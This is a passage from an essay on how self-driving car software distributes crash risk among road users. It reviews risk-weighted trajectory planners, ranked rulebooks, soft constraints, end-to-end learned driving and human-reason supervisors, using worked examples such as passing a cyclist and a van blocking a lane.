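When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist, its software determines how much room to leave. If the car keeps well to the right, a gust of wind could push the cyclist into it. If it moves towards the centre line, the cyclist is safer, but the car is more likely to hit oncoming traffic. On any one trip, probably nothing will happen in either position. Over millions of trips, the software's choice of position affects how many cyclists and how many people in cars get hurt.

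Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan made this argument in 2019, in their paper on the trolley and the bull bar. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call such situations "statistical trolleys". If the same traffic situation occurs a million times, some accidents become unavoidable, although nobody can say on which trips. Similarly, a bull bar, the metal frame some owners fit to the front of a car, protects the vehicle and makes a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian, but the owner never picks a victim.

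Goodall argued in 2016 that the ethics of self-driving cars should move away from trolley problems and towards managing risk. According to the summary in Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Goodall objects that trolley cases are rare, offer only two options, and assume certainty about both the surroundings and the outcome. Himmelreich accepts the points about certainty, which Nyholm and Smids also made, but rejects the one about rarity because even rare cases will happen eventually.

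In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) add a practical reason for starting with risk. Software often can't predict when a critical situation will occur or what kind it will be, so a rule that applies only in emergencies may start too late, but a rule about risk can apply all the time.

### Crossings and left turns

Himmelreich's examples are a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility, a left turn across oncoming traffic, and a busy junction. A human driver approaching the crossing just slows down a bit, but software needs an exact speed, and the right one depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely people are to be crossing at that time of day. Himmelreich calls this the challenge of *specificity*. Copying human drivers doesn't solve the problem, because whether they give way tends to vary with pedestrians' age, race and income. Pedestrians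 may also behave differently around driverless cars, for example by stepping out because they know the car will stop.

The other challenge is *scale*. One driver's habits make little difference to the total number of injuries, but a software setting applies to every car that uses it, at every crossing. Suppose a more cautious approach takes three extra seconds and a fleet passes ten million crossings a day. The delay adds up to more than 8,000 hours a day, and someone has to weigh that time against the injuries the extra caution prevents. Himmelreich points out that drivers make this trade-off between safety and mobility by feel, whereas a company has to set a policy for it.

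His most troubling example is based on United States law, where damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants lose. A company that wanted to keep its legal exposure constant would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. The cars could do this without identifying anyone, and no single trip would look like discrimination.

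### Passing a cyclist

The table uses invented numbers for the cyclist case to show how the rules for distributing harm apply to ordinary driving. It gives each person's risk of serious injury per million passes.

| Position | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep close to the cyclist | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Move out | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

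A car programmed to minimise total risk stays close to the cyclist as it passes, while one programmed to equalise risks, or to protect whoever is worst off, gives the cyclist more room. If a fleet makes ten million such passes a year, giving more room saves 30 cyclists from injury but injures 40 more people in cars.

A passenger-protecting car would also keep close to the cyclist, because that reduces its passenger's risk from 3 to 1. An observer couldn't tell whether the manufacturer wanted to minimise injuries or to favour its customers. Hölzer warns that a fall in total crashes can hide a shift of risk from people inside cars to people outside them, and this is a small example of how that could happen.

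There is a reasonable case for moving out even though it injures one more person per million passes. The passenger benefits from overtaking and the cyclist doesn't, and a bicycle brings much less danger to the road than a car. But the oncoming driver doesn't benefit either, and moving out triples her risk. The car could instead wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which would probably be safer for all three people but would make the passenger late.

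### A planner that weighs risks

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this kind of reasoning into open-source software. Their planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user nearby, discards unacceptable paths if it can, and chooses the best-scoring path from the rest. It repeats this ten times a second, looking two seconds ahead.

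To estimate the probability of a collision, the planner uses a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and the uncertainty around it. From this, the planner calculates how likely the car is to be in the same place as that road user at each moment.

It then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each side. The calculation starts with the sudden change in speed that road user $A$ would undergo in a collision with $B$:

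$$\Delta v_A = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here $m$ is mass and $u$ is the relative speed of the two, which the planner works out from their speeds and the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. Using American crash records, the researchers fitted curves that convert such changes into a probability of serious injury, with separate curves for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The planner uses that probability as its measure of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. It ignores age, gender and property damage.

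The planner multiplies this harm by the probability of the collision at each moment, and takes the highest result along a path as each road user's risk. The planner combines these risks into a cost, which Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral dissertation, writes as

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

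The $w$ terms are weights that someone has to choose, and $n$ is the number of road users. The other terms are:

- **Total risk** ($J_B$): the average of everyone's risks.
- **Inequality** ($J_E$): the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **Worst case** ($J_M$): the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on this path, however unlikely, adjusted to a scale similar to the other terms.
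- **Responsibility** ($J_R$): the sum of road users' risks, each multiplied by a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, according to how far that person is responsible for the danger.

The responsibility term discounts a person's risk. If a cyclist rides through a red light and her discount is 0.5, her risk counts half as much as other people's in the average. The discount never reaches 1, so her risk always counts for something, and endangering her is never an advantage in itself. The planner works out the area each person could reach without breaking traffic rules and assigns them responsibility for possible collisions outside it. It also slightly discounts the risk to drivers of motor vehicles because their vehicles are dangerous. Kauppinen's marathon runners, who followed a misleading sign into the road, would count as rule-breakers here. Geisslinger and his co-authors accept that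 software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

In the cyclist case, keeping close gives an average risk of 2.33 and an average difference of 2.67, while moving out gives 2.67 and 0.67. If the worst possible injury is equally bad in both positions and nobody is at fault, moving out has the lower cost when the weight on inequality is more than one-sixth of the weight on total risk.

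The planner applies a *maximum acceptable risk* before it weighs risk against comfort and speed. It may choose a path above this limit only if every available path exceeds it, and then it ignores comfort and speed. Geisslinger tested the limit with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtook because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, although no rule about overtaking required it to.

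### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. With equal weights, it exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than a planner that minimised only the car's own risk.

For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey. Each question asked participants to choose between two options affecting two people. For example, in one option the first person has an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second is safe. In the other, the first has a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second has a 20 per cent chance of the maximum harm of 1. The total expected harm is 0.48 either way, so the answer shows whether someone would rather share the risk or avoid the worst outcome. The average weights of the 247 participants, mostly young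 German men, were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst case and 11.7 per cent for equality.

The table shows the total harm from collisions in the 2,000 scenarios under different planners. "Vulnerable" means people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The third column also includes them.

| What the planner minimises | Harm to the car's side | Harm to all others | Of which vulnerable | Total |
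|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Even the selfish planner reduced harm to others by 60 per cent compared with a planner that ignored risk. When a car avoids a collision to protect its own occupants, it also protects the other party. Much of road safety therefore involves no conflict of interest.

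With the survey weights, harm to vulnerable people was less than half what it was under the selfish planner. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from them to the self-driving car. But the figures imply that harm to people in other vehicles rose from 3.16 to 4.23, about twice the increase for the self-driving car. That makes the result less generous than it first appears, because those people didn't choose to ride in the self-driving car.

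The planner that minimised only total risk did almost as well for vulnerable people and better for everyone else. So in these scenarios, nearly all the improvement came from counting other people's risks at all, and the terms for inequality and the worst case added very little.

The simulated traffic followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Geisslinger therefore couldn't test the responsibility term, and some collisions would probably not have happened with real drivers. The fixed paths also limit what we can conclude about the maximum acceptable risk. Setting the limit at one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a limit ten times stricter brought it back up to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that slowing or stopping caused accidents because the vehicles behind kept coming. Still, choosing a good limit reduced total harm about ten times as much as switching from selfish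 to survey weights did.

### Do the principles fit together?

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the debate after the planner's publication included the complaint that some of its principles had been taken out of context and could directly conflict.

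The principles conflict, and Geisslinger's dissertation gives examples. Under equality alone, it would be better for two people both to suffer the greatest possible harm for certain than for one of them to face a 10 per cent chance of a slight injury. Minimising total risk alone would mean giving one person a 50 per cent chance of the greatest harm rather than giving two people a 50 per cent chance of a moderate one. Geisslinger uses these cases to argue for combining the principles, so that each limits the others.

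That is a fair answer, since anyone who cares about more than one thing will face conflicts, and a weighted sum is one way to settle them. But it doesn't guarantee sensible results, because a large enough weight on equality would again favor harming both people.

The complaint about context seems stronger, at least for the worst-case term. The dissertation traces this term to Rawls, as Leben did with his own rule. But Leben's car compares people's chances of survival, while this planner compares only how bad an injury could be, so a one-in-a-billion chance of death counts as much as a near certainty. In the cyclist case, the term may not distinguish the two positions, although the cyclist's risk is 5 in one and 2 in the other. In the simulations, the worst-case planner harmed vulnerable people more than the selfish one did, even though its principle is meant to protect whoever is worst off.

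### Risk from the other person's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that Geisslinger's planner considers only the risks that the car itself can estimate. A self-driving car might overtake through another driver's blind spot and cut in ahead. The planner has the car's exact path, so it would rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver has barely seen the car and might be about to change lanes.

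For every possible collision, their planner therefore estimates both the car's risk, based on the car's information about the other road user, and that person's risk, based on what they probably know about the car. An "egoistic" setting minimises only the car's risk, an "altruistic" setting only other people's, and a "collective" setting the average of the two.

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the risk to the car itself by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic setting produced the most risk overall, because it put the car in so much danger.

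In one merging scenario, the car sped up and took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they couldn't, it slowed down and merged behind them into a larger gap. At the merging points, a collective car that others could predict had travelled slightly further than an egoistic one in the same time.

The collective setting still minimises total risk, with no extra concern for equality or for the worst-off person. With the original numbers, the car would keep close to the cyclist. But a cyclist can't easily see a car behind her. If that raised her risk by half in both positions, the totals would be 9.5 for keeping close and 9 for moving out, so the car would move out.

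It is hard to say how far the risk should rise. Tolksdorf and his co-authors set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels, because models of what other people expect a car to do are still at an early stage. It is also unclear how much of this added risk is physical danger. A driver who hasn't seen the car may steer into it, which is physically dangerous. If she has just noticed it and is frightened, her fear matters too, but it isn't a risk of injury. Adding the two together could lead a car to put one person in more physical danger to avoid frightening another.

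### Where people would put the car

Krügel and Uhl asked members of the German public to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants moved the car left or right on a screen, with 99 positions to choose from. They knew that an accident was very unlikely, that it was least likely in the middle, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. Each person saw one of 29 situations, which varied in how many people were in the other cars, whether a cyclist replaced one of those cars, and whether the participant was riding in the self-driving car.

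On average, people moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer passengers, and they moved it further as the difference in numbers grew. If they had cared only about avoiding accidents, they would have left it in the middle. The shifts were small, about two positions each time the ratio of passengers rose by one, as from 2:1 to 3:1.

People who imagined themselves as the passenger chose almost the same positions, even though leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. To check that they understood this, the researchers asked 57 people which of two pictures showed the lower accident risk, and 50 chose correctly. Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma found in the 2016 surveys may be less severe when people face risks instead of certain death. They compare it to rescuing a child from a burning building, which someone may be much more willing to do if they have some chance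 of surviving.

This is plausible, but people also make a sacrifice more easily when it is small and hypothetical. Moving a car a few positions on a screen is not like choosing which car to buy for your family. The sample is also harder to treat as representative of the public, because the study included only the 1,807 of 4,104 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

Cyclists received slightly more room than a car with one person in it. Cyclists' vulnerability can't easily explain this, since every collision in the study was fatal for everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest the extra room could be justified because cyclists put other people at less risk. None of the three terms in Geisslinger's survey covers that reason.

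### When safety comes first, but whose?

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts what a car should take into account when it plans a manoeuvre. They also showed the experts a case much like the one with the cyclist. A self-driving car carrying a commuter who has an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double yellow line forbids crossing into it.

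The experts' reasons fell into 13 categories. The experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about obeying the traffic rule, and disagreed more about efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. The researchers propose that a car should be able to depart from a strict rule when following it would undermine an important value, as long as the departure is well justified and stays within limits.

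This helps with the empty lane, where crossing the line may give the cyclist more room and endanger nobody. It helps less when a car is coming the other way. People who agree to put safety first can still disagree about whether to stay close to the cyclist or move out, because each position is safer for somebody. Suryana and colleagues note that common benchmarks for self-driving cars, such as matching a "competent and careful" driver, mostly cover situations where safer driving benefits everyone. Most ordinary driving is probably like that, but those benchmarks don't specify how to divide the remaining risk.

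### Dilemmas inside the weights

Thinking about risk avoids some of the difficulties with dilemma cases. Nobody has to choose a victim in advance, and engineers can compare predictions with actual injuries. Compromise is also easier, because a car can pass a cyclist anywhere between the two positions in the table, whereas in a dilemma case it must either swerve or not. People who disagree may be able to settle on a distance they can all tolerate.

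People can still disagree about the principles. In the cyclist case, whether the car moves out depends on whether equality gets more than one-sixth of the weight given to total risk, and we can't use the software to decide whether it should. Geisslinger wants society to reach a consensus on the weights, and says that the average of his survey answers is only a compromise. If cars used that average, a participant who gave equality no weight and one who gave it a great deal would both get weights they didn't choose.

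Some choices don't appear among the weights. Geisslinger's planner gives each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian one risk, and its harm model ignores how many people are inside a vehicle. Suppose it faces the truck case with the earlier chances of death: 0.6 for each passenger if the car stays in its lane, or 0.1 for each passenger and 0.8 for the pedestrian if it swerves. If we leave out the truck driver and treat every death as the greatest possible harm, the planner's total risk is 0.6 for staying and 0.9 for swerving. Staying also spreads the risk more equally, so the car stays whatever the weights are.

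If engineers changed the software to list the six people separately, the totals would be 3.0 and 1.3, and the car would swerve unless equality had more than 8.5 times the weight of total risk. So a planner built for everyday traffic also determines what the car does in the truck case. The result depends on what its designers chose to count, and they may have made that choice for convenience. Krügel and Uhl's participants took the number of passengers into account, so many of them would probably object if they knew this.

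They would have trouble finding out by watching the car. Geisslinger reports that selfish and ethical planners usually choose paths that look almost the same in a single scenario, and that the differences show up only in totals across many scenarios. If a car passes a cyclist at a metre and a half, she can't tell how much weight its software gave to her safety. To find out, she would need injury figures from a great many trips or access to the cost function.

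## How a moral rule is written into driving software, and how it can be lost

Engineers can write a moral rule into the cost function, for example as a weight on a cyclist's safety, or as a *constraint*, a limit that removes some paths before the planner compares the costs of the others. The most important rule might be a constraint, so reading the cost function alone could miss it. Ethics can therefore be programmed into a car, at least in the sense that a programmer can write down a rule and the planner will apply it. The rule is much less certain to do what its author wanted once the car is on the road, and some companies now build cars in which nobody writes such a rule.

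### Duties as constraints, goods as costs

Gerdes and Thornton turn duties into constraints and keep costs for things that people will trade against each other, such as a smooth ride and a quick trip. They don't write everything as a cost because very large differences between costs can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing steering. This could happen if an engineer set the cost of hitting a pedestrian at a million times that of a sharp turn of the wheel. With a constraint, the car takes a path that avoids the pedestrian whenever one exists, however abrupt the steering.

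Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint. The optimisation problem then has no solution, but the car will still go somewhere. Engineers deal with this by using a *soft constraint*, which the planner can break at a price:

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; J(u) + \rho\, s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(u) \le s,\;\; s \ge 0$$

Here $u$ is the steering and braking, $J$ is the ordinary objective function, and $g(u)$ measures how far the car breaks the rule, for example in metres over a line. The slack $s$ is the size of the violation, and $\rho$ is its penalty weight. If $\rho$ is high enough, $s$ stays at zero whenever the car can obey the rule, and otherwise the car breaks the rule as little as it can. An engineer can also set which rule the car breaks first by giving the rules different weights. Gerdes and Thornton point out that such a car follows duties until it reaches a dilemma, and then weighs consequences.

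Gerdes and Thornton suggest three rules, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle means hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object means hitting a person or a vehicle. To follow these rules, software only has to sort objects into types, not predict injuries. Taken literally, though, the rules would require a car to crash head-on into another car to avoid bumping a pedestrian at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the rules will sometimes give worse results than a calculation of harm would. They think society might tolerate that in rare crashes in return for a clear respect for human life.

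### The van in the lane

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a similar case. When they treated the lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there. That may be the safest result for the car, but its passengers don't reach their destination, and the drivers behind have a longer obstacle to get around.

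If the software penalizes crossing the lane line rather than forbidding it, the car can pass a stopped van. Suppose the penalty equals 30 seconds of delay. The car will wait for a van that the software predicts will leave in 20 seconds and go around one that it predicts will stay for two minutes, provided that a separate constraint against collisions allows it to use the other lane. The engineer can lower the penalty where overtaking is legal but should keep it high on a blind bend, because the collision constraint doesn't protect against a car that the sensors can't detect yet.

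Gerdes and Thornton favour this combination of strict rules about collisions and flexible traffic laws because people already drive that way. Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely, and those drivers kept rolling. Still, the pair find programming a car to bend the law systematically "somewhat unsettling".

### Ranked rules

Engineers can also rank rules without giving them numerical weights. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule scores every possible path by how badly the path breaks it, and a "rulebook" puts the rules in order of priority. If every rule has its own rank, the planner compares paths on the top rule first and considers a lower rule only when the paths tie on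 all the higher ones. A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked or give them equal rank. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the ordinary weighted sum as the case in which all rules have equal rank.

The table applies each method to the van, with avoiding collisions always as the most important rule.

| How the engineer treats the line | Van will leave in 20 seconds | Van will stay | Only crossing avoids a crash |
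|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Waits | Waits | No permitted path |
| Cost equal to 30 seconds | Waits | Passes | Crosses |
| Ranked above delay | Waits | Waits | Crosses |
| Ranked below delay | Passes | Passes | Crosses |

No ranking of these rules makes the car wait at first and then pass after a long delay. Censi and colleagues solve this by adding a rule against being blocked and ranking it above staying in lane. But someone then has to decide how long a van must be stopped before it counts as blocking the road, which is much the same as deciding how much delay justifies crossing the line.

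Another of their examples puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. When an obstacle blocks the lane and an oncoming vehicle fills the other one, the car hits the obstacle. In the truck case, this ranking would keep the car in its lane, because the truck driver caused that crash and the car would be at fault for hitting the pedestrian. The car would stay in its lane even with fifty passengers on board, so the ranking has the same problem with large numbers as Lawlor's rule against swerving.

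Like Leben's rule, strict ranking has trouble with near-ties. If one path has a 1.0 in a billion chance of hitting someone and another has a 1.1 in a billion chance, the top rule requires the first path even if it takes an hour longer. The lower rules would almost never affect the choice unless an engineer chose a difference in risk small enough to ignore, or set a maximum acceptable risk, as Geisslinger did.

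The software also has very little time to calculate. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner, built at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, that replans ten times a second. A strict ranking would require it to solve several problems in sequence each time, so the researchers put the rules into four tiers (safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency) with very different penalties for breaking them. They acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can then outweigh a breach in a higher one. The planner's only hard limits are on acceleration, steering and speed, while avoiding a collision is a soft constraint with the highest penalty.

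They also charge for the square of each violation, which makes the calculation more reliable but makes small violations nearly free. Suppose the car gains $b$ for every metre it cuts into the safety margin around a person. The planner then minimises $\rho s^2 - bs$, which gives

$$s = \frac{b}{2\rho}$$

The car cuts into the margin a little no matter how high the penalty weight $\rho$ is. With a linear penalty of $\rho s$, it would stay out of the margin once $\rho$ exceeded $b$. Engineers chose the form of the penalty for numerical reasons, but their choice also affects whether the car ever fully follows the rule. The effect was modest in 150 recorded traffic scenarios. On average, the planner followed the safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded human drivers, although its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower.

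Rankings can match people's judgements fairly well. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) compared a rulebook with human preferences between pairs of paths in 92 scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the majority 81 per cent of the time, and the typical individual did so about 84 per cent of the time, which left little room for a single ranking to do better. Choosing a separate ranking for each scenario raised the rulebook's agreement to 86 per cent. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard ranking favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

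The wording of a rule mattered too. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs of paths. People could agree that cars should keep to their own side without noticing that they hadn't decided how much of the car this applied to.

### Errors between the rule and the road

The three collision rules require the car to identify what it is about to hit. Suppose the software estimates a 49 per cent chance that a shape by the kerb is a person and a 51 per cent chance that it is a bin. If it acts on the likelier label, the car may steer into the shape to avoid another vehicle. A cost function that assigned 100 to hitting a person, 10 to hitting a vehicle and 1 to hitting a bin would give hitting the shape an expected cost of about 49.5, so the car would hit the vehicle instead.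 Ranked rules are easier to explain to the public, but a small error in perception can reverse what they require. Engineers could have the car treat anything that might be a person as one, but it would then often brake hard for bins.

Some evidence also supports Hölzer's warning that cars may detect children less reliably. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which perception models missed children at a rate 20 per cent higher than adults. A planner may also leave a detected person out of its calculation. The Torc planner's collision rule, for example, covers only three tracked road users at a time, which keeps the problem small enough to solve quickly.

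A rule can fail because of a wrong prediction, even when perception is perfect. Say the car needs six seconds to pass the van and return to its lane, and an oncoming car is 100 metres from the point where it will return. The software predicts that the oncoming car will hold a steady 50 km/h and cover 83 metres in that time, so its rule against collisions permits the manoeuvre. If the oncoming driver speeds up to an average of 70 km/h, that car covers 117 metres and the two may collide, even though the software followed its rule for the speed it predicted.

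Rules that depend on people's chances of survival, such as Leben's, also need facts about age and health that a car can only estimate. Gerdes and Thornton propose rules that don't need these facts but cover only the car's own collisions. They note that a car might escape a crash in a way that makes one unavoidable for other vehicles.

Tyre grip limits how quickly a car can stop, whatever its software does. By the earlier braking formula, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road, and about 25 if rain has halved the friction. A planner that assumed a dry road could wait too long to brake for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Even if it braked at once, the car would hit him at about 22 km/h. With the right estimate of grip, the car might have slowed down earlier or steered around him.

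### When the car learns to drive from data

With all these errors, an engineer can still inspect and correct the written rule. In *end-to-end* driving, one neural network turns camera images and other sensor readings into the car's movements. Engineers usually train it on examples of human driving, the way ALVINN learned to steer. No line of code sets the weight given to a solid line or a cyclist's safety.

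Tesla has moved to this design. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to prefer separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The British company Wayve also trains a single model for the whole driving task. Elluswamy wrote in October 2025 that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", as Teslarati reported, and that training on human data gives them values that match people's. One of his examples is a car that briefly enters an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, a choice that would be hard to write as a rule.

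A network that copies human drivers may also copy the self-protection and bias that Goodall and Himmelreich described, however, and its training data contain few emergencies. If a share $p$ of the examples are emergencies, the error that training tries to reduce is roughly

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{everyday}} + p\,L_{\text{emergency}}$$

If one training example in a million is an emergency, and errors are about the same size in emergencies and ordinary driving, eliminating every error in emergencies would lower the total error by only a millionth. Training would give up that entire improvement for a slightly larger one in ordinary driving. To counter this, engineers can add more emergencies, real or simulated, or penalise certain mistakes more heavily. These decisions then set the software's priorities, as the weights in a cost function did before.

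Waymo also relies heavily on learned models, and its *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) puts a large "foundation model" at the centre of its system. But in August 2026 Waymo warned that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures", and said a separate safety system in its cars monitors every path the driving software proposes. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh". Waymo has a commercial interest in criticising its rivals' design, but some independent evidence supports combining learned and rule-based methods. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that learned planners score substantially higher on nuPlan, a common driving benchmark, when researchers add a rule-based component.

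A separate check would be a natural place for a moral rule because it can reject a path regardless of why the network proposed it. The check is less useful when every proposed path will hurt someone. Waymo describes its check as AI-based, so engineers may not be able to read all of its criteria as written rules either.

### Two programmers and a training set

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), argue that machine learning undermines the usual framing of the debate, in which people ask what a car should do in a particular crash and assume that engineers can then program the answer. With machine learning, engineers can only choose how to train the car, and training for one situation can change how it behaves in others. They compare this to training a dog, which can't be made to sit by rewiring its brain.

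They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to leave unavoidable crashes out of the training data, because they are rare and training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving. The other thinks the car must do the right thing in a crash, however rare crashes are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet trained only on ordinary driving causes 1,000 deaths a year in ordinary traffic and kills five people instead of one in each of two dilemmas, for a total of 1,010 deaths. Training on dilemmas would save eight people, but if it made ordinary driving 1 per cent more deadly, the total would rise to 1,012.

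Both programmers should then prefer the car that sometimes kills five people to spare one. They are still following the principle of saving the most lives, but applying it to the whole design. Basl and Behrends think this is a better objection to using trolley cases than the ones Nyholm and Smids gave. A thought experiment can include probabilities and legal liability, but engineers still can't learn from a verdict about one crash how to train a car for every situation it will meet.

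The argument is convincing where such a trade-off exists, but whether it does depends on the technology. If training on dilemmas made ordinary driving only 0.5 per cent more deadly, the total would be 1,007 and the second programmer would be right. Engineers could also leave the main network alone and add a separate component for emergencies. When Basl and Behrends wrote, they could say confidently only that machine learning was central to how cars detect objects. If a car uses learning for detection but has a written cost function, engineers can still put a rule about crashes in that function. Their argument fits Tesla's current design better than it fitted many cars in 2020.

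### An ethical decision head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues built a separate component of this kind, described in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026). It takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use for chatbots. People compare pairs of outcomes, a "reward model" learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the component learns to choose actions the reward model scores highly. The voting-based system also learned from such comparisons, but this component had only two raters, both students.

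Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and worked out which action would minimise casualties in each. After training with human feedback, the component chose that action in only 42.5 per cent of test scenarios. When it was trained without the feedback, using a reward based directly on the scenario, it peaked at 90.3 per cent. A "Kantian" version always stayed on course, but this was by definition the right answer in every scenario, so they use the result only to check that the training worked.

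Mbrice and colleagues report that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked active swerving, and conclude that the component learned human ethics as people practise it. The evidence for this is weak. Swerving left was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, so a component that always swerved left would have been right about half the time. The component trained on human feedback never swerved left, although it did swerve right, and it is hard to think of a moral view that permits swerving in only one direction. The training probably failed, at least in part, and they themselves say the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences.

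The 90.3 per cent figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the input already included the number of pedestrians in each direction. The experiment shows that a network can learn to pick the smaller number when given the counts, which is the easy part of the task for a real car.

### Supervising the car with human reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, keep the planner and add a supervisor that detects when the car's behaviour conflicts with people's reasons. Their test case is much like the one with the commuter, the cyclist and the double yellow line. The supervisor continuously scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three people: a policymaker, who wants the car to stay in its lane; a cyclist, who wants space and dislikes being followed; and a driver,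 who wants to arrive. If any score falls below 0.7, the car looks for a new path, and the planner can temporarily reduce the penalty for entering the forbidden lane.

In simulation, the ordinary car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. In the car with the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist, arriving in 18 seconds. An engineer can read the scores afterwards and see why the car changed its plan, which is an advantage over a learned network.

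The scores contain moral judgements of their own, though. The driver's score starts to fall after ten seconds of close following, and the policymaker's when the car crosses the centre line:

$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2\,(t-10)}, \qquad R_{\text{policymaker}} = e^{-0.2\,d}$$

Here $t$ is the time in seconds and $d$ is the distance over the line, presumably in metres. Because both formulas use 0.2, one more second of impatience counts the same as one more metre into the oncoming lane. The researchers say that engineers can adjust these constants. The test has no score for an oncoming driver, who would care most about that metre. The supervisor only signals that something is wrong and doesn't decide whose reasons should prevail when they conflict.

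*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, takes up that choice and scores four ways of dealing with the cyclist: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights for the policymaker, driver and cyclist, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Few cyclists would call that a fair balance. The method averages each score over the whole manoeuvre, so a frightening two-second pass may lower the cyclist's score less than a long period of being followed.

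Small changes in the weights could make the car choose a different path, and Suryana and colleagues don't claim to know which weights are right. They add a "balance" factor to discourage engineers from ignoring anyone. But for a given set of weights, this factor multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number, so it can't change which path the car chooses unless someone's weight is zero. In that case, every path scores zero.

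### Testing without an agreed answer

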